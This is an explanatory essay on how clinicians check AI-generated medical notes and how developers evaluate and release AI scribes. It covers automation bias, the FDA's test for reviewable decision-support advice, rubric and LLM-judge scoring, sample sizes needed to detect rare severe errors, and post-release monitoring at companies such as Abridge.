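Errors about physical acts can be easier to catch, because a reader can check them against a clear memory or record. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from it removed the claim, and the least experienced one left it in. One error is too few to estimate how often physicians catch errors like this.

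Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because the doctor has to notice that something is missing without a wrong sentence to draw her attention. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) raises this concern but does not test it.

### Automation bias and falling vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, shows how strong it can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it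 was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Experience helped, but fewer than half of the experts' ratings were correct when the suggestion was wrong. Training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The group whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group whose advice had none.

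A different problem, vigilance decrement, builds up over time. AHRQ explains that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Suppose a doctor signs 20 notes a day, and one in 20 contains a serious error. She can catch about one a day, which reminds her to keep looking. If a better model reduces the rate to one in 400, she will meet a serious error about once a month. She may then catch a smaller share of the errors, but her patients are still better off unless the share she misses rises as steeply as the error rate fell.

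The experiments on AI drafts are weak evidence about this long decline in vigilance, because they were short and the AI made many errors. Four of the 18 messages were faulty, and so were 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions. A working scribe would rarely make errors this often, so doctors would have fewer reminders that it can be wrong and could be less vigilant than in these experiments. On the other hand, the doctor was present at the visit and has a real patient to worry about.

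The doctor may also remember the visit less well than if she had written the note herself. AHRQ points out that people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it. Developers therefore have a reason to have the draft ready before the patient leaves, while the doctor can still ask about anything that looks wrong. By evening, she may have seen 15 other patients, several with a cough, and may confuse their visits.

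### Links, warnings and shorter drafts

A developer can reduce checking time by linking each sentence of a note to its source, as Abridge does with Linked Evidence. A doctor who doubts a dose can then go straight to its source instead of searching the transcript. If each link takes five seconds to check, checking a 29-sentence note would take nearly two and a half minutes, but checking only the five sentences that mention doses or allergies would take 25 seconds.

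Abridge has not published data on how many more errors doctors catch with these links. They can't help with omissions, because a missing sentence has no link to click. They may also give false reassurance. If the note says Prozac and the link leads to the patient saying "Prozac I think", the doctor may stop there and miss the correction to Lexapro a few seconds later. The link should therefore show the surrounding conversation and any later mention of the drug.

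*A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function* proposes that scribes compare drafts with the patient's record and flag disagreements, so that clinicians don't have to spot them unaided. For example, a warning that the note lists 50 mg and the record lists 15 mg would show the doctor exactly where to look. The proposal is untested, and the paper acknowledges that the record may be out of date.

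The evidence is better for warnings about uncertain advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in the use of AI. They evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. The rating was averaged across three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

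The trial tested the two cues together, so the benefit could have come from either. Half of the cases contained errors, so there were far more errors to flag than there would be in a clinic. The lights also depend on three models detecting a fourth model's mistake. If all three miss it, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong answer and has more reason to trust it than if there were no light. Too many yellow lights would also lead to alert fatigue.

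Shorter drafts should help doctors catch errors because they take less time to read and contain fewer claims to check, but no trial described here has tested this. At NYU Langone, the longer AI drafts received fewer edits and kept more unsupported claims, which is consistent with the idea, but those drafts differed from the physicians' in much more than length. Shortening drafts also risks omitting something important. It is safer to cut repetition and irrelevant detail first, and to put the drugs, doses, allergies and plan where a hurried reader will look.

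### Questions for the clinician

Some facts are missing from a draft because nobody said them aloud. The scribe can leave these out, guess them or ask the clinician. Cohen, Shah and colleagues at Amazon (2026) studied the last option in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*. They compared AI drafts from 3,000 real primary care visits with the notes in the patients' records, and had a language model classify why each fact was missing.

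| Why the draft lacked the fact | Share of missing facts |
|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's record | 32.9% |
| The clinician saw or measured it but did not say it | 32.0% |
| It was in the transcript, but the model left it out | 14.9% |
| The conversation only implied it | 11.2% |
| The clinician used everyday words where the record is specific | 2.6% |
| Speech recognition garbled it | 0.8% |
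| Other | 5.6% |

The researchers estimate that a short question to the clinician could recover about 47% of the missing facts, mainly the unspoken and implied ones. A medical scribe they interviewed gave the example "What was heard on lung auscultation?" (auscultation is listening with a stethoscope). A doctor can answer "crackles at both bases" in a few seconds, which fills a gap where the model might otherwise write a stock phrase like "lungs clear".

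In one tested system, the model drafts the note, asks one question of up to 20 words, receives an answer of up to five words and updates the draft. It can repeat this or stop if it has nothing useful to ask. Without questions, the notes from the real visits contained 46.9% of the facts in the reference notes, compared with 48.2% after one question and 48.8% after five. Billing code accuracy improved much more, from 31.4 to 44.3 on a 100-point scale after five questions, but the useful questions about codes were also harder to answer.

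These gains in the notes are small, given that the model was questioning an ideal clinician. Another language model simulated the clinician and could see the reference note, so it never forgot anything or refused to answer. About 9% of the 21,309 question-and-answer turns made the output worse. Often the question was about something already settled, or the model rewrote the draft after an answer that added nothing. A developer can prevent some of this damage by having the software change the draft only when an answer contains new information.

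Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the burden on the clinician. If each question takes ten seconds to read and answer, five questions per visit would take a doctor with 20 visits nearly 17 minutes a day, most of the roughly 20 minutes that the scribe saved practitioners in Wisconsin. One question per visit would take just over three minutes a day, and in this study it provided roughly two-thirds of the gain in completeness. For notes, simple questions brought nearly all the benefit, so a developer could allow a single easy question, asked only when the answer matters.

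### The FDA's test for reviewable advice

Under US law, a clinician's ability to review software's advice is a reason to regulate the software less. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets the law on which decision support tools count as medical devices. A tool falls outside the legal definition only if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that it must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

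FDA (2026) recommends that developers meet this criterion by identifying the information the tool uses, describing in plain language how they built and tested it, and showing what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. To avoid information overload, the agency advises developers to put the information that matters most for the decision first and make further detail available as needed. Some developers may have to run usability tests to find out whether clinicians can really review the advice.

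Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review. FDA adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. In one of its examples, software that predicts a patient's risk of heart attacks and similar events could avoid oversight, but not if it predicts that risk for the next 24 hours. FDA used to discuss urgency under the third criterion and has now moved it to the fourth. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, observes that the approach is otherwise unchanged and that FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

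By this reasoning, a tool that tells a doctor whether a patient with a fever after chemotherapy has febrile neutropenia would probably count as a device, because the decision is urgent. Showing the doctor the patient's blood count and the guideline would still be useful, but it would not exempt the tool. The voice agent that phones patients after cataract surgery doesn't qualify for this exemption if it gives them medical recommendations, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

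The agency's reasoning about time is sound, but its test concerns what the software is intended to allow. A tool can make all its evidence available to a doctor who never opens it. The physicians who sent faulty messages unedited could also have read and corrected them.

### Whether review makes a tool safe

Companies often answer concerns about errors by pointing out that a clinician reviews every note. Abridge's white paper states that the company's automated checks and clinician review together ensure that notes entered into the record are accurate. Some evidence supports relying on review. In a speech-recognition study cited in *For the record*, human review of the notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This reduction of about 88% is far better than physicians achieved with the drafted messages.

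The share of errors that review catches matters a great deal at the scale of a working clinic. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians found that 5.3% of drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day goes through 1,000 drafts in about ten weeks, and at that rate 53 of them would contain such an error. About six of the 53 would remain if review caught 88% of them, and about 35 if it caught only a third, as in the experiment with patient messages. Neither catch rate comes from AI scribes, and the 53 include only errors that physicians noticed when asked to look for them, so the true numbers could be higher or lower.

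Doctors also make mistakes in the notes they write themselves. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by a scribe vendor that found unsupported claims in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. A hospital might reasonably accept somewhat more errors in exchange for less exhausted doctors, but it can't make that choice knowingly without measuring how many errors remain after clinicians review the notes.

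The tool may also change after doctors have learned how to check it. Afshar and Baumann warn that the vendor controls the scribe and may update it without notice, so it may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2. A doctor who has learned that the old version confused drug names may keep checking drug names while the new version leaves out allergies.

Review works best when the doctor knows something the software doesn't. In the scribe census, two of the three products wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the clinician had said that an examination was not possible, but the note still described the patient's rash as an examination finding. The doctor on that call can recognize the error without a transcript, provided she reads the sentence. She is much less likely to remember whether the patient said 15 or 50 milligrams, so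 the software should compare every dose with the recording and the patient's record before she sees the draft. Her few minutes of review are better spent checking the examination and the diagnosis.

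## Measuring safety and usability together and deciding on release

Suppose a company has built two new versions of its AI scribe and can release only one. The cautious version makes a severe error in 4 of every 1,000 drafts, and the quick version does so in 10 of every 1,000. In a timed test, doctors checked and corrected 70% of the cautious version's drafts within two minutes, and 85% of the quick version's. The company has to decide whether the quick version's convenience justifies six more severe errors per 1,000 drafts. It also has to know how far to trust these four numbers, which depends on who scored the drafts, what they looked for and how many they read.

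### Scales for the quality of a note

The Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) was designed for rating doctors' own notes. Readers score each note from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as whether it is accurate, well organized and up to date. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for summaries written by language models. The new version, PDSQI-9, drops two items and adds two, on citations and stigmatizing language. It keeps items for accuracy and thoroughness, which bear on safety, and for being succinct, organized and comprehensible, which bear on usability.

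Seven physicians used PDSQI-9 in 779 evaluations of summaries of real patients' records. Their scores were consistent (intraclass correlation 0.867, where 1 is perfect). Scores on the nine items tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha 0.879), which supports adding them into a total. But a company weighing safety against usability learns more from the separate items than from the total.

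The 0.867 is the reliability of several raters' average score. If it averages five raters, the reliability of a single rater would be about 0.57. The researchers had also told some of the models to make mistakes, and physicians can easily agree when one summary is much worse than another. Two reasonable versions of the same product would be harder to tell apart. Reliability also depends on the setting. Walker and colleagues found almost no agreement between raters who used PDQI-9 on emergency department notes.

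Each evaluation took about ten minutes, so a physician would need about 170 hours to evaluate 1,000 drafts once. The average score can also hide a dangerous error. A note with a wrong dose might get 2 for accuracy and 5 for each of the other eight PDQI-9 items, for an average of 4.7.

### Rubrics written by physicians

A rubric replaces general qualities with specific requirements that a reader can check. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped create the 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark.

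*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to HealthBench based on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, including documentation and questions about care. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each task. OpenAI built both the benchmark and the best-scoring system, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, which scored higher than physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

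The benchmark is deliberately difficult. Tasks that recent OpenAI models did poorly on are about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool of 15,079, and in about a third of the tasks physicians were trying to make the model fail. The scores are therefore useful for ranking systems but don't show how often an ordinary answer goes wrong. They also don't show whether a doctor could use an answer during a visit.

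OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports another comparison, in which physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. The reviewers judged the text of the answers, but in the Oxford trial, good answers from a model did not lead to good decisions by the people using it. A product for patients therefore also needs to be tested with patients.

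For clinical notes, the right criteria depend on the visit. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write rubrics for 823 cases, mostly segments of real visits, with two rubrics per case. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes the scribe they tested. Each criterion has a weight w, and an LLM judge decides how fully the note satisfies it, from 0 to 1 (s). The score is

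100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Every rubric had to include one criterion for completeness and one for not repeating information already in the patient's chart, so a scribe could not get full marks by writing down everything. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, goes further and includes a length limit for each case in its criteria.

A weighted score can still hide a severe error. In the case of the woman whose warfarin ran out, a clinician might give 4 of 10 points to recording that she restarts it tonight. A note that leaves this out could still score up to 60%.

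To test a rubric, the clinician who wrote it picked the best and worst of three to five notes for the same case. The LLM judge then scored each note three times. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians created, 3,060 passed. The median gap between the best and worst notes' scores was 82.9% for the accepted rubrics, partly because the researchers had discarded rubrics that failed this test.

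Over seven versions of the scribe, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%, mostly when the company switched to newer language models. In the last three versions, at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%, but another quarter scored about 81% or less. A company deciding on a release should read the notes in that bottom quarter, because the median does not reflect how low they scored.

Shah and colleagues also had a language model write rubrics, at about two cents each versus $29.50 for a clinician's. They used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two rubrics ranked ten notes, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. In the last three versions, tau was 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's rubric and the model's, and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that two rubrics put about 70% of pairs of notes in the same order.

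This does not show that the model judges notes as well as a clinician. Agreement between clinicians had been higher, at 0.47 to 0.57, when the notes were worse and differed more. Two rubrics can also produce similar rankings for different reasons. Cheap rubrics are sensible for testing every small change to a scribe, but clinicians should still write the criteria for errors that could injure someone.

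### Checklists from complaints, and blinded comparisons

Developers can also take their criteria from users. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) used comments and star ratings from about 22,000 visits recorded with Abridge's scribe. They had a language model turn the comments into yes-or-no questions about a note's assessment and plan. They then removed duplicates and questions that a language model could not apply reliably, and kept 25. One example is whether the note gives a reason for each medication change. Yazdany found such reasons missing from the scribe's plans.

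Clinical experts had compared 109 pairs of notes, and the notes they preferred scored significantly higher on this checklist. A ten-question checklist that a model wrote without seeing any feedback showed no significant difference. The feedback checklist also predicted star ratings more accurately (70% compared with 62%). But the prediction used the topics of the doctors' comments, so this result doesn't show that scoring a note with the checklist would predict its rating.

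The checklist may miss errors that doctors overlook, and it leaves out questions that apply only to some visits, such as whether the plan for a patient on warfarin includes a blood test.

*Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, describes how Abridge runs a blinded comparison before releasing a new model. A clinician reads two drafts for the same visit, without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better one. Abridge can check the results as they come in and stop once they are conclusive. With ordinary statistics, stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false winners, so Abridge uses a method that limits this risk however long the comparison runs.

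Reviewers comparing two drafts of a note can respond to things no rubric mentions, such as an odd tone or an order that makes the note tiring to read. But a preference doesn't show how good either draft is, because reviewers will still pick one even if both leave out a penicillin allergy.

### Where LLM judges and clinicians disagree

Many of these instruments now rely on an LLM judge because clinicians can't read every draft. Teams calibrate a judge by comparing its scores with clinicians' scores. *MedConsultBench* (2026) describes a procedure in which two clinicians independently score the same outputs, using the rubric the judge will use. The researchers then compare the judge's scores with the clinicians' agreed scores.

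The percentage of agreement can be misleading. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested judges on 6,853 HealthBench criteria that physicians had already marked as met or not met. A judge that always answered "met" would match the physicians' consensus 85.2% of the time and never find a fault. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

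κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the judge that always answers "met", the observed and expected agreement are both 85.2%, so kappa is 0.

Good AI judges can match clinicians on some tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. But a judge that works on one task may fail on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models as judges on five sets of clinical answers already scored by physicians. On a set of difficult diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians on 68% of answers, about as often as physicians agreed with each other. GPT-5 agreed on 30% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 28%.

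Gemini gave the same answers to those cases an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave them 59% and Claude 57%. A company that changed its judge could therefore see its product's score fall by 17 points without any change to the product. Adding a constant to the scores wouldn't fix this, because Claude gave the lowest scores on one set of cases and the highest on another.

Training helped more than instructions. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model on 93 physician-scored answers from only two of the diagnostic cases, and its agreement with physicians rose from 46% to 61%. Including scored examples in the prompt did not consistently help. A judge trained this way learns the standards of one panel of physicians, including any leniency.

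LLM judges seem to be least reliable on safety. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of Indonesian questions about clinical nutrition, had a dietitian and two nutritionists rate 50 answers. Two LLM judges came close to the experts on factual accuracy and completeness but rated safety much too high. The experts also disagreed with each other on safety, with average scores of 2.94, 3.88 and 4.66 out of 5, so it is unclear which of them a judge should match. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) measured agreement among three LLM judges on a scale similar to kappa. They agreed fairly well on whether an answer stated a dose (0.70) but poorly on whether it was overconfident (about 0.3).

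LLM judges also often miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that differed by a single error. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would get 50%. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. If an LLM judge counted the company's four and ten severe errors, both versions probably make more.

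A judge also has to decide how much an error matters, which *Inside 847 Production Clinical AI Notes* (Fox, 2026) treats as a separate task from finding it. Written definitions help judges rate severity. In the study of omissions, agreement between two models on severity rose from a kappa of 0.18 to 0.66 with a written rubric, although the second test also used different models and more items.

Adding more judges may not make the score more accurate. HealthManagement's *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries* reports that several judges working together did no better than the best single one. Disagreements between judges can still help identify unclear criteria. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), the criteria that most divided a panel of five judges were ones that experts had separately found unclear, so the researchers sent them back for rewriting.

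### Combining the scores

Once the company has checked its numbers and believes them, the simplest way to choose is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its importance and adds the results. The company first has to turn severe errors into a safety score. It could use the percentage of drafts without a severe error, or a scale on which no severe errors earn 100 points and 20 per 1,000 drafts earn zero. The table gives safety and usability equal weight.

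| | Cautious version | Quick version |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors per 1,000 drafts | 4 | 10 |
| Usability score | 70 | 85 |
| Safety score, as % of drafts without a severe error | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Average with usability | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Safety score, from 100 (no errors) to 0 (20 per 1,000) | 80 | 50 |
| Average with usability | 75.0 | 67.5 |

With the same errors and the same weights, the quick version wins on the percentage scale and the cautious version wins on the other. Severe errors are so rare that a large difference in danger amounts to only 0.6 points on the percentage scale. The cautious version would win on that scale only if safety had more than 96% of the weight, whereas on the other scale it would need just over a third. A company that says it gives safety "half the weight" therefore reveals very little about what it will accept.

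A weighted sum forces the company to decide how much each kind of failure counts, and it can handle many small considerations at once. It works well for choosing between a slightly shorter note and a slightly better organized one. But it is dangerous for severe errors, because enough convenience can make up for any number of them in the total score.

A Pareto comparison doesn't require weighting the measures. One version beats another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Neither of the company's versions beats the other. If a third version made ten severe errors per 1,000 drafts and had a usability score of 75, the company could drop it, because the quick version is equally safe and easier to use. This method can eliminate bad candidates without an argument about values, but it often leaves several versions to choose from.

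The company could also set a ceiling on severe errors and pick the most usable version below it. With a ceiling of five per 1,000 drafts, it releases the cautious version. With a ceiling of 12, it releases the quick one. Usability can't make up for exceeding the ceiling, and a hospital can understand the rule and hold the company to it. But a ceiling of five makes 4.9 errors acceptable and 5.1 unacceptable, and the rule doesn't reward a version for staying well below the ceiling.

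Some evaluators apply a similar rule to each output. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), an online consultation passes only if its clinical decisions, consultation quality and use of software tools each pass. In Headway's *How we built and scaled high quality AI-generated notes* (2026), a therapy note fails if it has one violation of high or moderate severity, or three of low severity.

For a medical product, it seems best to set a ceiling on severe errors and then use a weighted sum for everything else. The ceiling should apply to signed notes, because usability affects how many errors doctors catch. Suppose doctors catch a quarter of the severe errors in the cautious version's drafts, which are slow to check, and three-quarters of those in the quick version's. The signed notes would then contain 3 severe errors per 1,000 with the cautious version and 2.5 with the quick one. Catch rates may be unlikely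 to differ this much, but the company can't rule it out by testing drafts alone.

### How many tests a rare error needs

A ceiling is only useful if the company can tell which side of it a version is on. If each test has probability p of failing and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Evaluators need 459 tests to have a 99% chance of seeing a failure at least once if it happens 1% of the time. Muppalla gives a round figure of 450, which yields a 98.91% chance. If the failure happens 0.5% of the time, they need 919. One failure is seldom enough to reveal a pattern, so Muppalla also suggests about 1,900 tests to see a 1% failure ten times. These would produce 19 failures on average, and at least ten about 99% of the time.

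The calculation assumes that the evaluator detects every failure. If an LLM judge detects only half of them, a 1% failure rate looks like 0.5%, and the number of tests needed again rises to 919. Versions of one scenario that differ only in the patient's name aren't independent tests, because the system will probably pass or fail them all for the same reason.

Abridge scored 99.5% on its safety test for decision support, but even a fairly large test leaves considerable uncertainty about the failure rate. If five of exactly 1,000 cases failed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, or about 2,000 to 12,000 potentially dangerous responses in a million similar cases. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors the judge missed or for test cases that are easier or harder than real questions. Abridge attributes most of the problems it found to limitations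 in the source material, which may be a reason to fix the sources but doesn't make the answers safer for a doctor who relies on them.

The company with two scribes has the same problem. Suppose it checks 1,000 of the cautious version's drafts and finds four severe errors. The true rate could still be about nine per 1,000, well above a ceiling of five. If it kept finding errors at the same rate, it would have to check about 11,000 drafts to be 95% confident that the version was below the ceiling. Few companies can have clinicians read that many for every update. They can set a separate ceiling for each type of visit where severe errors are most likely and test those visits more heavily, but they should not present the results as the rate for ordinary visits.

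### Correct advice and harmless advice

Hippocratic AI grades its voice agent's advice as correct or incorrect. It then grades incorrect advice by the harm it could have caused a patient who followed it, as no harm, minor harm, severe harm or death.

In the talk, Muppalla said Hippocratic AI's system had a no-harm rate of 99.89%, compared with about 81% for human clinicians. But according to AI Engineer's write-up, the company's technical report lists the clinicians' figure under correct advice and has a separate category for no harm. An invented example with 1,000 answers each shows the effect of mixing the two categories.

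| Grade | AI agent | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 970 | 810 |
| Wrong, but no harm | 28 | 180 |
| Minor harm | 2 | 8 |
| Severe harm | 0 | 2 |
| Death | 0 | 0 |

The agent's advice is harmless in 99.8% of cases and the nurses' advice in 99.0%, a gap of 0.8 points. The nurses' advice is correct in 81.0% of cases, and comparing that figure with the agent's 99.8% for harmlessness gives a gap of almost 19 points. A reader who saw only this second comparison might think that nurses endanger nearly one patient in five.

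The agent is still better in this example, since it gives harmful advice twice per 1,000 answers and the nurses do so ten times. The real difference in harm between Hippocratic AI's system and clinicians may be larger or smaller. To measure it, the company would have to grade both on the same scale, preferably with graders who don't know which answers came from the AI.

### A release at Abridge

Abridge first tests new models on recordings of past visits, with identifying details removed. For a cardiology model, for example, it might choose recordings of patients who have had several procedures, because their histories are hard to summarize. Automated measures rule out poor candidate models early, and licensed clinicians then make blinded comparisons.

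Abridge's *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* (2026) describes further steps for models tailored to one medical specialty. LLM judges check for facts attributed to the wrong person and check that the new model is no worse than the old one (non-inferiority). Abridge's clinical staff compare real examples, and outside auditors review hundreds more.

The new model then goes to a small "alpha" group of doctors whom Abridge has trained to edit with particular care and comment in detail. They are a sensible first group because they are more likely to catch a dangerous error before it reaches a patient's record, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to how many errors ordinary users will catch. The model next goes to a larger "beta" group, then to randomly chosen groups of clinicians, and finally to everyone.

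Abridge can run an A/B test by randomly assigning some clinicians to the new model and others to the old one during the same period. A live dashboard compares the two groups' star ratings and how much they edit or rewrite the drafts. In some specialties, redundant uses of phrases such as "history of" fell from 46.8% to 2.5%. That makes notes more pleasant to read, but the figure doesn't measure severe errors.

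An A/B test can measure usability much sooner than safety. The company with two scribes would need about 120 drafts from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 85% of drafts checked in time. It would need about 3,000 from each to have the same chance of detecting the difference between four and ten severe errors per 1,000 drafts, and someone would have to check every draft against the recording. A company that stops the test when the dashboard looks convincing will usually know which version doctors prefer but very little about which is more dangerous.

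Abridge's clinical team first tested its decision-support tool with hundreds of queries in many specialties. Abridge then gave the tool to a few clinicians at partner hospitals, and later to whole departments. It can adjust the tool or withdraw a version at any stage. Withdrawing a version prevents further errors from it, but someone still has to find the patients whose doctors have already acted on a wrong answer.

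Abridge installs its specialty updates without notifying or retraining doctors. This spares them interruptions, but Afshar and Baumann warn about this kind of unannounced change. A short message listing the most affected sections would take seconds to read.

### What edits and ratings can hide

After release, Abridge continues to monitor edits, ratings and comments. Comments have revealed problems its tests missed, such as misspelled names of new drugs and notes that confused a parent with an infant patient. Ratings can also reveal a problem with one group of visits. Over several months, the average rating for visits in Spanish rose from 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5, close to the 4.3 for visits in English.

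But doctors rate few of their notes. Oberst and colleagues mention tens of thousands of ratings in three months, while the system was handling hundreds of thousands of visits a week, so at most a few percent of notes were rated. Doctors who are delighted or annoyed may be more likely to respond. The meaning of a rating also changes as the product improves. Abridge's users once complained about medical problems missing from the plan. After the company fixed this, they complained more about the order of the problems.

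An edit may correct a dangerous dose or only replace "child" with "client". A doctor may also add something she forgot to say aloud, which isn't the scribe's mistake. A team that uses edits to measure safety has to sort them by what they changed and how much the change mattered.

An unedited draft is harder to interpret, because it may be perfect or the doctor may have signed it without reading it. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain ten severe errors and doctors correct seven. The company then makes the drafts more fluent but no more accurate, and doctors correct only four. Edits fall and ratings may well rise, but the signed notes now contain six severe errors instead of three.

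Some teams score drafts by how closely they match the signed notes. The speaker in GoTranscript's *How to Evaluate AI-Generated Clinical Notes Reliably* does this every night, but says the team also needs other measures because a note the doctor didn't edit may still contain errors. Notes that clinicians write themselves are also an unreliable standard. The study of omissions by LLM judges checked 98 reference notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in each.

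Automated monitoring covers more outputs but can miss the same errors every day. OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT's health responses flagged by its monitors for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. The company doesn't give the actual share, and the monitors count only errors they can detect. Muppalla reports 200 million clinical interactions without a significant safety incident but doesn't explain how Hippocratic AI looks for incidents. If the agent wrongly reassured a patient who then went to an unconnected hospital, the company might never hear about it.

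Checking a random sample of signed notes against the recordings avoids most of these problems, because the sample will include notes that nobody edited, rated or flagged. A small sample can be enough to notice common errors, but detecting rare ones takes a large sample, as it does in tests before release.

### Model, interface or workplace

Suppose such an audit finds that one clinic's signed notes often contain wrong doses. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* divides a scribe's performance into three levels, and the cause could lie at any of them. The technical level covers speech recognition and the language models that write the draft. The interface level covers how clinicians see and correct the draft. The system level covers the workplace, including the rooms, the schedule and who is responsible for reviewing notes.

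The team can start with the recording. If the patient clearly says "fifteen" and the transcript has "fifty", the error began with speech recognition. If the transcript is right and the draft is wrong, it began with the language model. Running the same recordings through an updated version would show whether the update has fixed either problem. If the recording itself is unclear, the cause may be a noisy room or a phone under a pile of papers, and a better language model won't help much.

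The team also has to find out why the doctor didn't correct the dose, which it can do by watching doctors review drafts in a simulation. If they miss the error because the medication list is collapsed at the bottom of the screen, the interface needs to change. The scribe's maker may not be able to change it alone, because the health record software often controls what other companies can display. The same scribe can therefore look different in two hospitals.

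If doctors find the error easily in the simulation but not in the clinic, the team should look at how the working day is organized. Perhaps this clinic schedules visits every ten minutes, and doctors sign all their notes after the last patient has gone. The team could compare it with another clinic that has the same software and fewer errors. The remedy might be to leave five minutes between visits, which the team would not have discovered by testing the model.

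Technical tests are the cheapest of the three and observation in a working clinic is the most expensive, so the paper suggests starting with the technical level. This order doesn't rank the levels by importance, according to the paper, because a severe failure at any level can be reason enough not to use the tool. The paper also says that most US health care organizations can't run their own technical tests and will have to rely on vendors or academic centers for the results. But even a small clinic could compare 20 recordings with the signed notes. That is far too few to estimate the rate of rare errors, but if one note in five has a wrong dose, the clinic will almost certainly find at least one.
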